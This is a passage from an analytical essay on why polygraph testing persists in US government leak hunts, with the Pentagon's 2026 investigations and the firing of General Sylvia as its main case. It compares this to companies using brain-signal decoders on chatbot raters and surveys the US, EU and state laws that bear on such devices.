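The Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction. In October 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a plan for random polygraph tests and nondisclosure agreements at Pentagon headquarters. In the summer of 2026, after the press published classified details about weapons stockpiles, examiners tested several dozen people, including some of the country's highest-ranking officers. *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) cites two sources who said that nobody failed the questions about leaking to the media. The leaker may not have been in the group, or the test may have missed them.

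In late October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, a senior planner on the Joint Staff, over accusations that he had leaked classified information (Stewart, 2026, *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information*). An unnamed Pentagon official told journalists that Sylvia had failed three polygraph tests. The news site Axios obtained an internal report stating that he had admitted giving classified information to two reporters (Gosztola, 2026, *Leak Outing Fired General As Alleged Leaker Likely Violated Privacy Law*). If the report is accurate, the test results may well have been correct.

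In the Pentagon's public defence, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, cited an "extensive" Air Force investigation rather than the polygraph, and said that leaks put service members' lives at risk (Brest, 2026, *Leak investigation led to firing of Joint Staff member and DOJ referral*). The Pentagon referred the matter to the Justice Department.

Critics object both to the polygraph and to the way officials use it. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026), former CIA officer Brian O'Neill calls polygraphs "more theater than fact" and worries about how certain they seem. Lawyers told CBS News that announcing a fired general's results may have been illegal (*Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws*, 2026). Gosztola argues that such tests can pick out the wrong person and discourage employees from reporting waste and fraud.

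The tests can also affect people who never fail one. *Trump Administration Using Polygraphs to Investigate Unclassified Leaks*, a Reuters report on the Department of Homeland Security, describes an employee who was asked to take the test and resigned for fear of a false accusation. Another employee went on paid leave after an inconclusive result. The department said it was "unapologetic" about its efforts to find leakers.

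The Pentagon is modernising its polygraph programme. Slides from the project described AI tools for judging trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After scientists and lawyers criticised the project, officials said the current work uses no chatbots and does not analyse voices or facial expressions, according to *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). They did not address other AI models for detecting deceptive language.

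### Why a weak test survives

Officials mostly see the test succeed. They remember people who fail and then confess, and these confessions distort their impression of the test just as they distort accuracy studies. The interview may do more than the recording to prompt a confession, but the two effects are hard to tell apart because both happen in the same room on the same day.

People whom the test wrongly clears look the same as innocent people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the agency recognised those mistakes only after other evidence had exposed him. Wrong accusations are also hard to correct. In 1982, polygraph tests meant to find a leaker on the Pentagon's 30-member Defense Resources Board led to a false accusation against an official named John Tillson. He was cleared only because the reporter who had received the leak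 assured the defense secretary that Tillson was not the source. Reporters seldom do this, so similar mistakes may have gone undiscovered.

People can also use a test result to end an argument that the evidence has left open. The Department of Energy justified its 1999 polygraph programme partly by saying that a test would let employees quickly resolve counterintelligence questions about themselves. "He failed three polygraph tests" sounds more conclusive than "the investigators doubt him". But an innocent person who is frightened by a question may react strongly to it every time, so three failures can sound like more evidence than they are.

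Institutions under pressure also need to show that they are doing something. The Department of Energy started polygraph screening after an espionage scandal, and POGO describes how James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, expanded testing after damaging leaks. An official who abolishes the test will take the blame for the next leak because they can no longer say that everyone passed.

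### If a company trusted the score

Suppose a company trusts its decoder's estimates of what raters think over the scores they give. A rater gives an answer nine out of ten, the decoder estimates four, and the company records a four. The rater can protest, but has no better evidence than the opinion the company has just rejected. In Tillson's case a reporter knew the truth, but nobody else can vouch for what a rater thought of an answer. Of the reasons the polygraph remains in use, the authority people give to a machine's number would probably carry over to decoders most easily.

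If the company tells raters that the headset's reading differs from their answer and asks whether they want to reconsider, some may change their answers, which would be a milder equivalent of confessing. Suppose the decoder is worthless and matches 50 of 100 like-or-dislike ratings by chance. If 15 of the other 50 raters change their answers to fit, the match rate rises to 65%, and the decoder appears to have detected 15 insincere ratings. The company can avoid this by asking for second ratings without revealing the decoder's estimate, and by including answers that matched the estimate.

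Missed errors would also recur, because nobody has a reason to inspect an answer that the rater liked and the decoder scored highly. But a company can check a random sample of such answers at any time, while a security agency can't easily find out which of its cleared employees are spies.

The pressure to keep using the measure would probably be weaker. A company could stop using its headsets without causing a scandal, and it could compare chatbots trained with and without them. The pressure could grow if the company had advertised its chatbot as trained on people's true feelings, or had begun using the headsets to supervise its staff.

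### The law on paid raters

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even requesting that employees or applicants take a lie detector test. It exempts government employers, so it does not stop the Pentagon's tests. Private employers have a few narrow exceptions, such as investigating a theft.

Whether this act covers a device depends on the device's purpose. Besides the polygraph, it covers any similar device used to give an opinion on whether a person is honest, which could include an EEG headset or a sweat sensor. A headset that only estimates how much a rater likes an answer probably falls outside the act. A company that uses the same headset to find insincere raters comes much closer to running a lie detector test. The act protects employees and job applicants, so its protection is less certain for the many raters who work as contractors.

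The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fatigue and pain do not count as emotions under the act, but its preamble lists satisfaction as one, so it is hard to argue that a decoder of satisfaction falls outside the ban.

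The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. A program that infers emotion from brain waves, heart rate, a face or a way of typing can fall under it, but one that reads only the words of a written comment does not. The guidelines interpret "workplace" to include online work and self-employed people. The exceptions for medical and safety reasons do not cover training a better chatbot. The act also exempts some research and development, which may protect a laboratory study with volunteers, but a company that routinely used a finished decoder on its raters would have a much weaker claim to that exemption. A communication aid for a patient at home is not a workplace system.

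At least four US states had passed laws on neural data by the end of 2025. They regulate how companies handle the data and do not ban measuring approval. Their definitions differ so much that the choice of sensor can decide whether a law applies:

| Law | Brain waves | Sweating and heart rate | Paid raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since 2025 | Covered | Unclear; excludes data inferred from non-neural information | Covered if the business is large enough |
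| Colorado, in force since 2024 | Covered if used for identification | Covered if used for identification | Excluded when acting as employees |
| Connecticut, in force since July 2026 | Covered | Not covered; limited to the central nervous system | Excluded when acting as employees |
| Montana, in force since October 2025 | Covered | Probably not; excludes physical effects such as breathing rate and pupil size | Unclear |

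California's privacy law is the most relevant to raters because it applies to workers as well as customers. It gives people a right to know what a business collects and to limit some uses of sensitive data. It is less clear whether the law covers fNIRS, which measures blood flow rather than nerve cell activity directly. States have been amending these laws quickly, so employers need to check the current text.

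People need to be told how their recordings will be used because companies can reuse them. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* (2026) describes an investigation by the journal *Science* and the Pulitzer Center, which found that several makers of EEG devices were using customers' recordings to develop AI models. The companies had not at first made this clear in their privacy policies. Raters who let a company measure their approval may likewise not expect it to use the same recordings to study their attention or health.

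A company could avoid much of the state legislation by replacing EEG headsets with wristbands that record sweat and heart rate. The European ban would still apply, because it depends on what the program infers about the worker, and so would the polygraph act if the company used the wristbands to judge honesty.
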